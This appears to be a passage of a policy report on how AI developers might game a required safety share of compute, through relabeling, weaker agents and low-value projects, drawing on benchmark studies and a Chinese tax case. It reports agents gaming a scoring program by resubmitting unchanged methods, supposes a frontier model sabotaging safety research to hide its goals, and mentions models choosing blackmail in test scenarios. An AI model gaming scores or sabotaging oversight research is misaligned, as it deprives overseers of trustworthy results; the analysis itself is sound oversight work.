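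The August pause could also have raised OpenAI's safety share without any increase in the compute used for safety. A significant number of workloads remained paused, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to its new, more secure systems first. Suppose a developer uses 5 units of compute for safety, 50 for capability research and 45 for customers. If it pauses half of the capability research and leaves those chips idle, safety's share of the compute in use rises from 5 percent to about 6.7 percent. A developer that chose which weeks to report could pick weeks when a pause had raised its share.

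Press accounts of Anthropic's September figures differ in the base and in what they count. Scripps News reported that 6 to 12 percent of the company's computing resources, depending on the task, went to safety monitoring. Reuters reported that safety received 6 percent of research compute and 12 percent of the compute behind AI-run research. These are almost certainly the same figures, and Reuters' version is more specific and probably right. If so, 6 and 12 percent are shares of two different totals rather than the ends of a range. Neither total is all of Anthropic's compute, and both shares cover safety work more broadly than monitoring.

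### Counting people, agents or money

Counting staff avoids the problem of defining compute but has other problems. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm in London, searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 people among more than 11,000 employees, according to a Bloomberg opinion column that Mint carried. That is about 3.4 percent. The columnist had first asked the companies for their own numbers, but they declined to give any.

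OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that Glass.ai's figure of 119 for the company "materially understates" how many people work on reducing risks from advanced AI. This is a fair objection to a count of full-time specialists, which leaves out an engineer who spends two days a week on safety, but none of the companies offered a better figure.

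The count could also be too high in places, because Glass.ai included temporary fellows and participants in bug bounty programs, who are often outsiders that a company pays to report flaws. It also counted people who protect users from harm today together with people who study how future models might escape control. The estimate is good enough to show that full-time safety specialists are a small minority, but too rough to tell whether a company is at 3 percent or 6, which is the kind of difference a safety floor would have to detect.

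The share of staff who work on safety is also becoming a worse measure of safety's share of research labor, as AI agents do more of the work. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. At that ratio, a company with 1,000 researchers would get 3,100 agent-workdays for each day its staff worked. If 100 of those researchers worked on safety and ran one agent each, and the others ran the rest, safety would have 10 percent of the people, about 3 percent of the agent labor and about 5 percent of the two combined. The company could truthfully report any of these figures as safety's share of research labor.

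The amount of compute in an agent-day also varies, because an agent can run on a large or small model and use more or less compute on each step. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that the median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of agent compute a day, or roughly $150,000 over a working year. A colleague whose agents ran on a cheap model might log the same number of agent-days for a tenth of the money.

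Measuring the share by spending combines people and chips in one total, but the result depends on the prices the developer uses. Suppose safety takes 10 of every 100 chip-hours, each chip-hour costs the developer $2, and a cloud company would charge $4 for it. If the developer values the safety hours at the market price and the rest at cost, safety accounts for $40 out of $220, or 18 percent. Counting chips avoids the pricing problem, but then an old chip counts as much as a new one that does several times the work.

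## Relabeling capability work as safety work

Even after the parties agree on the base, the period and the unit, the developer decides which projects count as safety. Relabeling means counting work as safety work when the developer would otherwise have called it capability or product work. It is probably the easiest way to meet a safety share, because the developer doesn't have to move any chips to different work.

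The developer first looks through its existing plans for projects with a plausible safety benefit, such as making its agents less likely to delete a customer's files. It describes each project by that benefit, leaves out the commercial reason, and counts the project's compute toward the safety share. Because these projects take up part of the share, the developer has to give fewer chips to safety researchers and can keep more for capability research.

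Suppose a developer uses 45 units of compute for customers, 50 for capability research and 5 for safety, and a new agreement requires 15 for safety. To comply honestly without reducing customers' compute, the developer would have to cut capability research to 40 units. But it might instead take 10 units of reliability work already planned within the 50 and relabel them as safety work. It would then report the same 15 units of safety and 40 of capability as an honest developer, without changing any project.

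Work the developer had already planned has a recovery rate of 1, but such work is limited. Once the developer runs out of planned projects that it can believably describe as safety work, it has to change other projects to fit the label, and the recovery rate falls. A floor is therefore easiest to fill by relabeling when it is only slightly above the amount of safety work the developer already does.

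### Projects with two honest descriptions

Training on human feedback is the best-known borderline case. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Developers use this method to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but people also prefer cleverer answers. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) list arguments on both sides that they consider too weak to settle the matter without data. One is that training on preferences between more and less competent answers makes a model generally smarter. What people compare is a better guide to whether the training is safety work than the name of the method. The training is mostly safety work if they choose between two equally skilled answers, one of which would help a poisoner, but it is product work if they choose between a good summary and a bad one.

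Instruction following also has both commercial and safety value. Customers pay for a model that writes 200 words when asked for 200. The safety case is stronger for instructions that get in the way of finishing the task. For example, a user might tell an agent to repair a program without touching the live database, when the quickest repair would touch it. A single training run may well teach a model to follow both kinds of instruction.

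Robustness means that a model keeps working properly on inputs unlike its training data. A chatbot that handles typos is a better product, and a self-driving car that fails in unusual situations is hard to sell. Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) has a clearer safety purpose, although it also spares the company embarrassment.

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Whether one counts as safety work depends on who uses the result and for what. A developer could use the same coding test to find out whether a model is capable of dangerous hacking and to choose which version to sell. The test has a safety function if a worrying score can delay a release or lead to new safeguards, but it is part of product development if the score goes only to the team trying to raise it.

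Product monitoring can catch a customer who wants help with a weapon, or an AI agent that hides what it did. The same system may also catch stolen credit cards and crashed servers, which any online business has to watch for. Studying which attacks the monitor misses is safety research, but running it every day is closer to operations.

Safety researchers share infrastructure with the rest of the company, such as storage, training software and secure computer systems. Suppose this infrastructure takes 10 units of compute and safety projects account for 8 percent of its use. Safety's share would be 0.8 units. If the developer improved the infrastructure's security and then counted all of it as safety work, it would add 10 units to its safety total, twice the 5 units of safety research in the example above.

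### Would the work have happened anyway?

Counted safety work has additionality if the developer would not have done it without the agreement. For real safety research as a whole, the additional amount is

$$A = E_{\text{with}} - E_{\text{without}},$$

where $E_{\text{with}}$ is the real safety research the developer does under the agreement and $E_{\text{without}}$ is what it would have done otherwise. The relabeling developer above reports 15 units, but $A$ is zero because it does 5 units of real research either way. An honest developer would have added 10.

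Whether the agreement caused a project is a better test than the project's label because it doesn't depend on how anyone describes the work. Lawyers could dispute whether reliability training is safety work, but if the project was in the product plan with the same budget the year before the agreement, the agreement almost certainly didn't cause it.

Additionality measures what the agreement achieved, not whether a developer is honest. A company that already spent 25 percent of its compute on good safety research would add nothing under a 25 percent floor and would have done nothing wrong. A rule that credited only additional work would punish that company and favor one that had neglected safety until the agreement began. Additionality also doesn't guarantee quality, since a developer could start a project because of the floor and learn nothing from it.

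In practice, nobody can observe $E_{\text{without}}$. An auditor could read plans from before the agreement, but AI companies' plans go out of date quickly, and a developer that expected the agreement could drop a safety project beforehand and count it as new afterward. Even a plan that nobody has manipulated is an unreliable baseline, because the developer may not follow it. For example, an agreement that forced OpenAI to deliver the chips it had promised its Superalignment team would have produced additional research, even though that research was already planned.

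### Safety tests that track general capability

An auditor who can't settle the label or the counterfactual might instead check whether the counted work made the developer's models score better on safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring them. In 2024, Ren and colleagues investigated whether safety benchmarks measured anything separate from general capability. They used "safetywashing" to mean misrepresenting capability improvements as safety progress.

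They began with 26 chat models of the time, such as Llama-3 70B, and each model's scores on 12 capability benchmarks covering mathematics, medical questions, common sense and other subjects. They put the scores in a matrix $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have mean 0 and variance 1. Principal component analysis then finds the weights $w_j$ for which the combined score

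$$C_i = \sum_j B_{ij} w_j$$

varies most from model to model. This combined score $C_i$ is model $i$'s general capability score, and it accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in the whole matrix. Finally, they ranked the models by $C_i$ and by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100 percent means identical rankings, 0 means no relation and −100 percent means reversed rankings. Higher scores always mean safer behavior.

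| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long passages (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows less stereotyping | 28.5% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refuses harmful requests despite tricks | −31.4% |
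| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they studied were strongly correlated with capability. A developer could raise its scores on those benchmarks just by training a larger model. Correlations varied among the robustness tests. ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult language questions, had a correlation of 81.5 percent, while all three jailbreak tests had negative correlations.

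For comparison, the paper gives the average correlation between capability benchmarks, which is 67.5 percent. That figure is somewhat too low a standard, because a combined score is less noisy than any single test and so tends to correlate better with other tests. If one component explains 70.8 percent of the variation, the typical capability benchmark correlates with it at about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84 percent. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability tests by this standard. Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes, looks more distinct, with a correlation of 62.1 percent.

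Sometimes the choice of formula decides the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims to be 70 percent confident. One common measure, the Brier score, tracked accuracy almost perfectly, with a correlation of 95.5 percent, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had a correlation of only 20.1 percent. Ren and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the Brier score in two:

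$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p(1-p)\big].$$

Here $c$ is the model's stated confidence and $p$ is how often it is right at that confidence. Lower scores are better, and only the first term measures calibration. A model that always reports 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated and scores $0 + 0.21 = 0.21$. A more capable model that always reports 100 percent confidence and is right 90 percent of the time is overconfident, but gets a better score of $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$.

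None of this proves that a particular project is relabeled capability work. The correlations are across different models, whereas a safety researcher usually compares one model before and after a change, and the Brier score can be a fair measure of calibration in that setting. Ren and colleagues accept this but doubt that researchers would keep holding the model constant once companies competed on a score. They also point out that a high correlation may reflect a real safety property that improves as models become more capable, in which case the research is still safety work, though less urgent.

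A low correlation with capabilities doesn't show that a test measures safety, since a test that produced random numbers would also have a low correlation. WMDP's correlation is strongly negative because it is a knowledge test with the scoring reversed.

Later studies support part of the 2024 result. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 for their main analysis. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior were more strongly related to capability benchmarks than to one another, although the relation was negative for privacy and unsafe behavior. Accuracy on BBQ, a bias test, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report for new models. The findings held for models from both before and after October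 2024.

Models that did well on tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on tests of over-refusal, which measure whether a model also refuses harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) found the same trade-off in a statistical analysis of eight safety benchmarks and 134 models. A developer could therefore improve a model's refusal score by making it refuse more requests in general, which takes little research. The analysis also found that the eight benchmarks measured three distinct abilities, and that the ability measured by TruthfulQA was almost unrelated to how strictly a model refuses. An auditor who relied on a single benchmark would miss most of these patterns.

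Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, give more reason to doubt any simple rule about capability. They studied tests of AI agents on up to 22 models. In one test, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and decides which were unsafe. Scores on a measure that counts both missed unsafe records and harmless records wrongly flagged had a 71 percent correlation with scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test. For the share of harmless records correctly cleared, the correlation was only 16 percent. That correlation was 85 percent when the researchers had tested just nine models, so a correlation across 26 models, as in the 2024 study, could also change with a different set of models. R-Judge's headline score has a more basic flaw, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would beat five of the 21 models with valid results.

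Benchmark results could give an auditor grounds for asking about a project, but these findings suggest they are too unreliable to decide its label.

### Chinese firms and the research tax cut

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) measures relabeling in a Chinese tax program that, like a safety floor, set a minimum share. The program, InnoCom, cut a firm's income tax rate to 15 percent if its spending on research and development (R&D) reached a set fraction of sales. Until 2008 the threshold was 5 percent for every firm, and the standard tax rate for Chinese-owned firms was 33 percent. A reform then lowered the standard rate to 25 percent and set thresholds of 6 percent for small firms, 4 percent for medium ones and 3 percent for large ones. A large firm that reported 3 percent could then apply for the whole tax cut, while one that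 reported 2.9 percent was not eligible for any of it.

The researchers used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. In each size group, an unusual number of firms reported R&D right at their own group's threshold, but not at the thresholds for other groups. Large foreign-owned firms had low tax rates before the reform and started to cluster at 3 percent only after losing them. This is strong evidence that firms were responding to the tax cut.

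To find out how much of the response was relabeling, the researchers looked at firms' administrative expenses, which in China include R&D alongside travel, office equipment and administrators' salaries. Administrative expenses other than R&D dropped suddenly at each threshold. For large firms, the drop was 0.8 percent of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that firms had manipulated their sales figures or other costs.

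They then built a model in which each firm could do more research, relabel expenses or stay out of the program, and fitted it to the data for large firms. On average, relabeling accounted for 24.2 percent of the R&D that participating firms reported. The share was 4.3 percent at the 10th percentile of firms and 42.3 percent at the 90th. Firms with poor research opportunities relabeled more. Real R&D also rose, by 16.4 percent at the median firm.

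These figures can be used to estimate how much of the research was additional. Of every 100 yuan of reported R&D, about 24 were relabeled and 76 were real. If the real part had grown by 16.4 percent, about 65 of those 76 yuan would have gone to research anyway and only 11 were additional. The estimate is rough because it combines an average with a median, but it shows that additional research can fall far short of the reported total even when most of the total is real.

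Some of the drop may have innocent explanations. A firm that starts to care about its R&D total may notice research costs it had wrongly filed under administration, or may actually move money from administration to research. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop came from real changes, most of their other estimates barely moved.

AI companies could relabel a larger or smaller fraction than 24 percent. Every applicant to the Chinese program had to pass a special audit, and auditors can tell travel expenses from laboratory spending more easily than capability research from safety research, which suggests that AI developers could relabel more. But there are only a few frontier developers, and each attracts far more scrutiny than a typical Chinese manufacturer. The fraction also depends on the size of the incentive. In one of the study's simulations, with a 6 percent threshold,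 lowering the preferential tax rate from 21 to 10 percent raised the relabeled fraction by almost 10 percentage points.

This method of detection would work poorly on AI developers. The drop in office expenses was suspicious because a firm can expand its research without cutting its travel budget. A developer has a limited number of chips, so a sharp increase in safety compute leaves less for other work even if the developer is honest. An auditor would have to check whether the same teams were running the same code under a new heading. The Chinese study also had thousands of firms to compare, including some that the tax cut hadn't affected at first. If a safety floor bound every frontier developer, there would be no similar company outside it to compare them with.

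### When one project serves both purposes

A developer accused of relabeling could reply that nobody can cleanly separate safety from capability, and the AI Futures Project largely accepts this. Knowing which skill a project improves may not be enough to tell whether it is safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that the ability that makes a model a good chemistry tutor can also help someone do harm.

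Real safety research can make models more capable as a side effect, which is called a capability spillover. For example, a better method for finding mistakes in an agent's long tasks would help people oversee the agent, and the developer could also use it to train a more capable one. A company that funds such a project for its safety benefit and counts it as safety work isn't deceiving anyone.

But mixed work can advance capability by very different amounts. The AI Futures Project's assumption about spillovers works out at 0.2 units of capability research for each unit of safety research. A unit of relabeled capability work is worth a full unit. If a developer counts $s$ units as safety, relabels $r$ of them and gets a spillover of $\lambda$ from each real unit, its counted work advances capability by

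$$G = r + \lambda(s - r).$$

With $s = 25$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, an honest developer gets 5 units of capability progress from its safety share, while one that relabels 10 units gets 13. Even an auditor who could measure $G$ couldn't be sure that the second developer had relabeled work, because an honest developer with a spillover of 0.52 would also get 13. The AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could estimate how much a company would gain by using the capability insights from its safety work, and that regulators could adjust the floor accordingly. That would help control the pace of development, but regulators still wouldn't know how much of the counted work was real safety research.

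Spillovers also weaken the motive to cheat. In the small model of the developer's incentives, each unit of real safety research now returns $\lambda$ units of capability, so giving up a diverted unit costs the developer only $\delta - \lambda$, where $\delta$ is the recovery rate. For a recovery rate above $\lambda$, real safety research under a floor of $s$ becomes

$$E^* = \min\left(s, \; E_0\,\frac{1-\lambda}{\delta-\lambda}\right),$$

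where $E_0$ is what the developer would do without the floor. With $E_0 = 5$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the developer does 13.3 units of real research instead of the 10 it would do without spillovers. For relabeled work that it had already planned, though, $\delta$ is 1, the fraction equals 1 and the developer stays at 5 units however large the spillover is. The "inseparable" defense is therefore least convincing for projects that were already in the product plan.

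Ren and colleagues propose judging mixed work by whether it improves safety disproportionately, compared with a model's other properties. By this standard, a project could raise capability and still count as safety work if it made the model safer than others of similar ability. After adjusting for scores on two knowledge tests, Wang and colleagues found that models from different organizations still differed in how well they resisted jailbreaks and in how often they chose blackmail or leaks in fictional scenarios. This suggests that safety isn't just a by-product of capability. However, the result doesn't show that particular research caused the differences, because each organization supplied only a few models and knowledge tests are a narrow measure of ability.

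Dean and Larsen's stricter bookkeeping rule, which counts anything that improves capability as capability work, would avoid the argument. Under their rule, the method for finding agents' mistakes would get no safety credit, even if it reduced risk more than a narrower project that counted in full. The developer would still build the method if the improvement to its product were enough to justify the compute. The rule does harm when the product improvement justifies only part of the compute. If the method took 10 units of compute and was worth only 7 to the product, the developer might drop it for something less useful that counted.

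## Assigning weaker agents and older models to safety

A developer can label all its work honestly and still get little from its safety share by using worse agents for safety research than for capability research. The chips run for the agreed hours and the projects are really about safety, but a weaker model does the work, with less help.

### What a developer can vary without changing the count

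The choice of model probably matters most, and leaving safety researchers on the previous model changes neither their chip-hours nor their agent-hours.

A developer can also limit how much reasoning an agent writes out before it acts. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (September 2026) estimates that without written reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person roughly 15 to 40 minutes. In METR's tests, models that write out their reasoning have completed tasks that take a person many hours, although the two sets of tasks differ too much for a meaningful ratio. Less reasoning uses less compute. If the floor counts agent-hours, the developer can move the saved compute to capability research, but if it counts compute, the developer must still use the saved compute for safety, perhaps by running more agents.

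Spending on agents varies widely even within one company. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's 90th-percentile researcher used more than $7,000 of agent compute a day in mid-August, while the median researcher used about $600. The figures do not separate safety researchers from the rest.

Agents also need tools, such as web search or permission to launch experiments, and context, which is the code, documents and earlier results they can read as they work. Even a vague suggestion about where to start can make a large difference. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. When each agent got a different starting direction, together they closed 97 percent of the gap between the weak teacher and what the strong model could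 achieve with correct answers. Without assigned directions, the same number of agents running on the same model soon settled on similar ideas. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that these agents did almost three times as well as two human researchers, who had closed 23 percent of the gap, so the agents closed somewhat less than 70 percent.

A floor that counts chip-hours doesn't specify the type of chip, and OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly got mostly old ones. Counting calculations instead would remove most of the difference between old and new chips, but it wouldn't show how long each team waits for them. If an experiment takes two hours, a team whose jobs start at once can run 12 a day, one after another, and use each result to plan the next. If every job waits ten hours in a queue, the team can still run 12 a day with the same chip-hours by submitting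 six at a time, but it can learn from its results only twice a day.

The quality of the work also depends on the people who direct the agents. Over six months, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully involved at least one human intervention. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the company's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday therefore measures how much work people hand to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. A developer could put its least experienced staff in charge of its safety agents and still report the same number of agent-workdays.

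### What an eight-month lag costs

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. If the horizon doubles every $d$ months, a model that is $L$ months behind the newest has a horizon that is

$$2^{-L/d}$$

times as long. With a doubling time of four months, a model eight months behind has a quarter of the horizon. If the newest model can manage 16-hour tasks, the older one can manage 4-hour tasks.

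Estimates of the doubling time vary. Anthropic put it at roughly four months in June 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January, put it at 89 days for the period since 2024. At that rate, the older model would have only about 15 percent of the newer one's horizon, compared with 45 percent at the seven-month doubling time that METR measured over 2019 to 2025. The size of the gap today is also uncertain because the newest models are beyond what the test can reliably measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

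A model with a quarter of the horizon isn't necessarily a quarter as productive, because much research consists of tasks that both models can do. For illustration, suppose a model with horizon $h$ succeeds at a task of length $\ell$ with probability $h/(h+\ell)$, which is one half when $\ell = h$. Suppose also that the older model needs half as much compute per attempt. The last column of the table shows how many tasks the older model completes for each task the newer one completes with the same compute.

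| Length of task | Newer model succeeds | Older model succeeds | Ratio per attempt | Ratio per unit of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 97% | 89% | 0.92 | 1.83 |
| 4 hours | 80% | 50% | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 20% | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 64 hours | 20% | 6% | 0.29 | 0.59 |

If the floor is measured in compute, the developer can run twice as many copies of the older model, which is the better choice for the shorter tasks. Agent productivity in the formula for effective safety effort corresponds to the last column, because it compares agents at equal compute. If the floor is measured in agent-hours, the hours of any extra copies would count toward it, so the ratio per attempt applies and the developer keeps the compute it saves.

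Extra copies of the older model help less with a single hard problem. Two independent attempts at a 16-hour task would give it a 36 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 50 percent for one attempt by the newer model, and someone would still have to recognize the good answer. The success curve is also invented, and with a steeper one, the older model's success rate on long tasks could fall well below a quarter of the newer model's. An older model isn't always cheaper to run, since developers also find ways to make new models use less compute.

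Cheaper models sometimes perform almost as well as expensive ones. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), AI agents tried to improve on published machine-learning methods for 20 scientific benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 improved results by 10.4 percent on average and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 9.6 percent. Sonnet was the best agent on nine benchmarks and Opus on six. However, none of the benchmarks were safety research, and almost a third of Opus's average improvement came from a single benchmark.

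### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

The most detailed evidence on agents doing safety research comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026). The paper covers ten ways a model can behave against its developers' intentions, such as lying under pressure, flattering users or giving in to jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, propose a training method, and apply it to a small openly available model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

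A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. For each benchmark $b$, it calculated how much of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed:

$$\text{closed}(b) = \frac{\text{score}_b - \text{baseline}_b}{1 - \text{baseline}_b}.$$

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions, which penalizes uneven progress. A method that closed 64 percent of the gap on one benchmark and 1 percent on another would score only 8 percent. The program rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, and the researchers kept one safety benchmark hidden from the agents.

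The top method beat the untrained model's score on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large. The best method closed 82 percent of the gap for deception but only about 26 percent for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter. For seven of the failures, the researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours per idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

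The researchers also confirmed cheating by the agents in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance.

The results depended heavily on the checks around the agents. In one week-long run on a larger model, the highest-scoring submission got 48 on the combined safety measure, but the researchers rejected it because the model had started refusing too many harmless requests. The best submission that passed every check scored about 22. A developer that left out the check for refusals could have reported more than twice the progress from the same agents and chips. Another team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model processes), and its winning method closed 71 percent of the gap on that benchmark. On one benchmark the agents hadn't seen, the method closed 2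 percent of the gap, and on another it made the model worse.

Researchers already had a way to score every one of these failures. Chen and colleagues gave the paper's first version a broader title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, but "well-characterized" is more accurate. Much other safety research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that on tasks that are hard to supervise, agents could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. A stronger model might make fewer of those errors, or it might make them harder to spot.

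### How much a better model improves safety research

In one experiment in the August study, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to correct all ten failures in an early version of Opus 4.8, a stronger model that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could only create training data, not invent new training methods. The best result scored 65 percent on an automated audit, compared with 72 percent for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training. So a somewhat weaker model can do useful safety work on a stronger one, at least for failures that an audit can measure.

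However, the two models were close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on Epoch AI's index of general capability and Opus 4.8 scores 158. Epoch put recent progress at the frontier at about 14 points a year, so the two-point gap is less than two months of progress, while an eight-month lag would be about nine points. Sonnet's winning entry also had an advantage, because the agent had optimized for the same kind of audit that produced the final score. And the experiment compared Sonnet's work with Anthropic's own training, so it doesn't show how well Opus 4.8 would have done as the researcher.

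*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) compares a weaker and a stronger model as graders, not researchers, in training Claude Haiku 4.5 to write plans for alignment experiments. Training on grades from Haiku itself produced 39 percent of the improvement that training on grades from the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 did. This suggests a large loss from using the weaker grader, although the researchers measured improvement by Opus 4.5's grades, which favors the model trained on them.

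A better test would give weaker and stronger agents the same safety problem and the same compute. *RSI Arena* (2026) uses a related design. It has agents train the same base model, then tests the resulting models on 16 capability benchmarks and four safety benchmarks, but its summary measure of progress uses 12 of the capability benchmarks and none of the safety ones. These experiments provide too little evidence to support any particular discount for using an older model in safety research. The 0.5 for agent productivity in the earlier example could be much too low for routine testing and much too high for difficult open-ended work.

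### Honest reasons to use an older model

Safety researchers may prefer an older model because, after months of tests and daily use, they have a good idea of where it makes mistakes. They may also trust it more than the newest model. If the newest model had goals of its own, it could protect them by sabotaging research meant to detect them, and a weaker model would probably be less able to hide such sabotage.

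Researchers can also lose access to the strongest model because of security rules. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips allocated to reinforcement learning training on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent, and about 85 percent of the freed capacity went to other classes of model. An outsider who saw only the move to other models might have suspected a cut in quality, but the cause was a safety precaution.

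Some experiments need weak models as subjects. Wen and colleagues needed a weak teacher and a stronger student, and they chose small models for both so that each training run took less than two hours. Anthropic uses openly available models for all projects in its Fellows program, which produced both studies of automated researchers. However, results from small models may not carry over to larger ones. When Wen and colleagues tried one of their agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

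An auditor therefore has to distinguish the model under study from the model that does the research. In the April experiment, the models under study were small and old, but the agents doing the research ran on Opus 4.6. A log that listed only the models running on the chips could make good safety research look neglected.

### Comparing safety with capability work in the same company

Because there are so many honest reasons, the age of the safety team's models says little on its own. It is more informative to compare them with the models that the same company gives to capability researchers. If safety agents are $L_S$ months behind the company's best model and capability agents are $L_C$ months behind, the safety agents' horizon relative to the capability agents' is

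$$2^{-(L_S - L_C)/d}.$$

Suppose company A runs all its research agents on a model five months behind its best, because it hasn't finished testing the newest one. Company B runs its safety agents on a model four months behind its best and its capability agents on its newest. With a four-month doubling time, the ratio is 1 at company A and one half at company B. Under a limit on the age of safety researchers' models, A would look worse than B, even though only B gives safety work weaker agents than capability work.

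The comparison should cover similar tasks, since both kinds of researcher might sensibly use a cheap model to sort files and a strong one to design experiments. It should also include reasoning budgets and waiting times, because a safety team with formal access to the best model might be able to use it only when nobody else wants it. And it has to include unreleased models, which only the company can list.

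Company B might have an honest reason for even a large gap, such as not yet trusting its newest model with safety research. That would seem odd if the same model were helping to build its successor, where sabotage could do at least as much harm. But the company could reasonably answer that capability research is easier to check, since a new training method either raises scores or doesn't, whereas an error in safety research might go unnoticed for years. This answer would be more convincing if the company said in advance what the newest model had to demonstrate before safety researchers could use it, and then gave them the model once it had.

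## Filling the share with low-value safety projects

A developer could give its safety researchers the newest model, plenty of chips and short queues, but still learn little if it assigned them to questions whose answers hardly matter. All the work it counted toward the share would still be real safety research.

### How real safety research can be worth little

Extending a finished project is an easy way to use up compute. If a team has shown that its method for detecting lies works on one model, testing it on a very different model is a sensible check, but a test on a seventh similar model will probably just produce another paper with the expected result.

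Repeated evaluations can use almost any amount of compute. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice in 2 percent of test conversations, and the developer would delay its release only if the rate were above 10 percent. With 1,000 conversations, the standard error of the estimate is about 0.44 percentage points, so the rate is already clearly below the threshold. Running 100,000 conversations takes a hundred times the compute and cuts the error to 0.044 points, but doesn't change the decision. The larger test makes sense if the developer is looking for rare failures. A failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations has a 1 percent chance of appearing in the smaller test and a 63 percent chance of appearing in the larger one.

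Other projects, such as stopping a chatbot from insulting customers, mainly protect the product's reputation. They prevent some harm but reveal little about whether a future model would deceive its overseers. A manager who has to report progress every quarter may also prefer topics that reliably produce a score or a paper in that time.

A developer gains less from pointless safety research than from relabeling capability work as safety work, because the chips used for the research can't also be used for capability work. In the small model of the developer's incentives, such research has a recovery rate of zero, so the developer would have no reason to choose it. But the model leaves out two benefits to the developer. Easy projects need little attention from senior researchers, who can then work on capability, and the projects rarely produce findings that would delay a release.

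Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, describe a similar motive for neglecting research on "model organisms," simple AI systems that researchers deliberately train to deceive or misbehave so they can study the problem. The research could give governments evidence for new regulation, and a court might be more likely to find a company negligent if the company had known about a danger.

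The terms of an agreement can also push developers toward less useful projects. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own publication rule can do this, because a company might keep the code behind its products out of any research it had to publish. That could make the research less relevant to those products.

### When a few projects hold most of the value

How much a poor choice of projects costs depends on how unequal the projects are. For illustration, suppose safety staff propose 100 projects that need the same compute, and the safety share has room for 90. Suppose also that the projects' values are lognormal, meaning that the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Most projects are then worth little and a few are worth a great deal. The median project's value, relative to the mean, is

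$$e^{-\sigma^2/2},$$

and the best tenth of projects hold a fraction

$$\Phi(\sigma - 1.28)$$

of the total value, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$.

| $\sigma$ | Median project, relative to the mean | Value held by the best tenth | Value left without the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88% | 22% | 78% |
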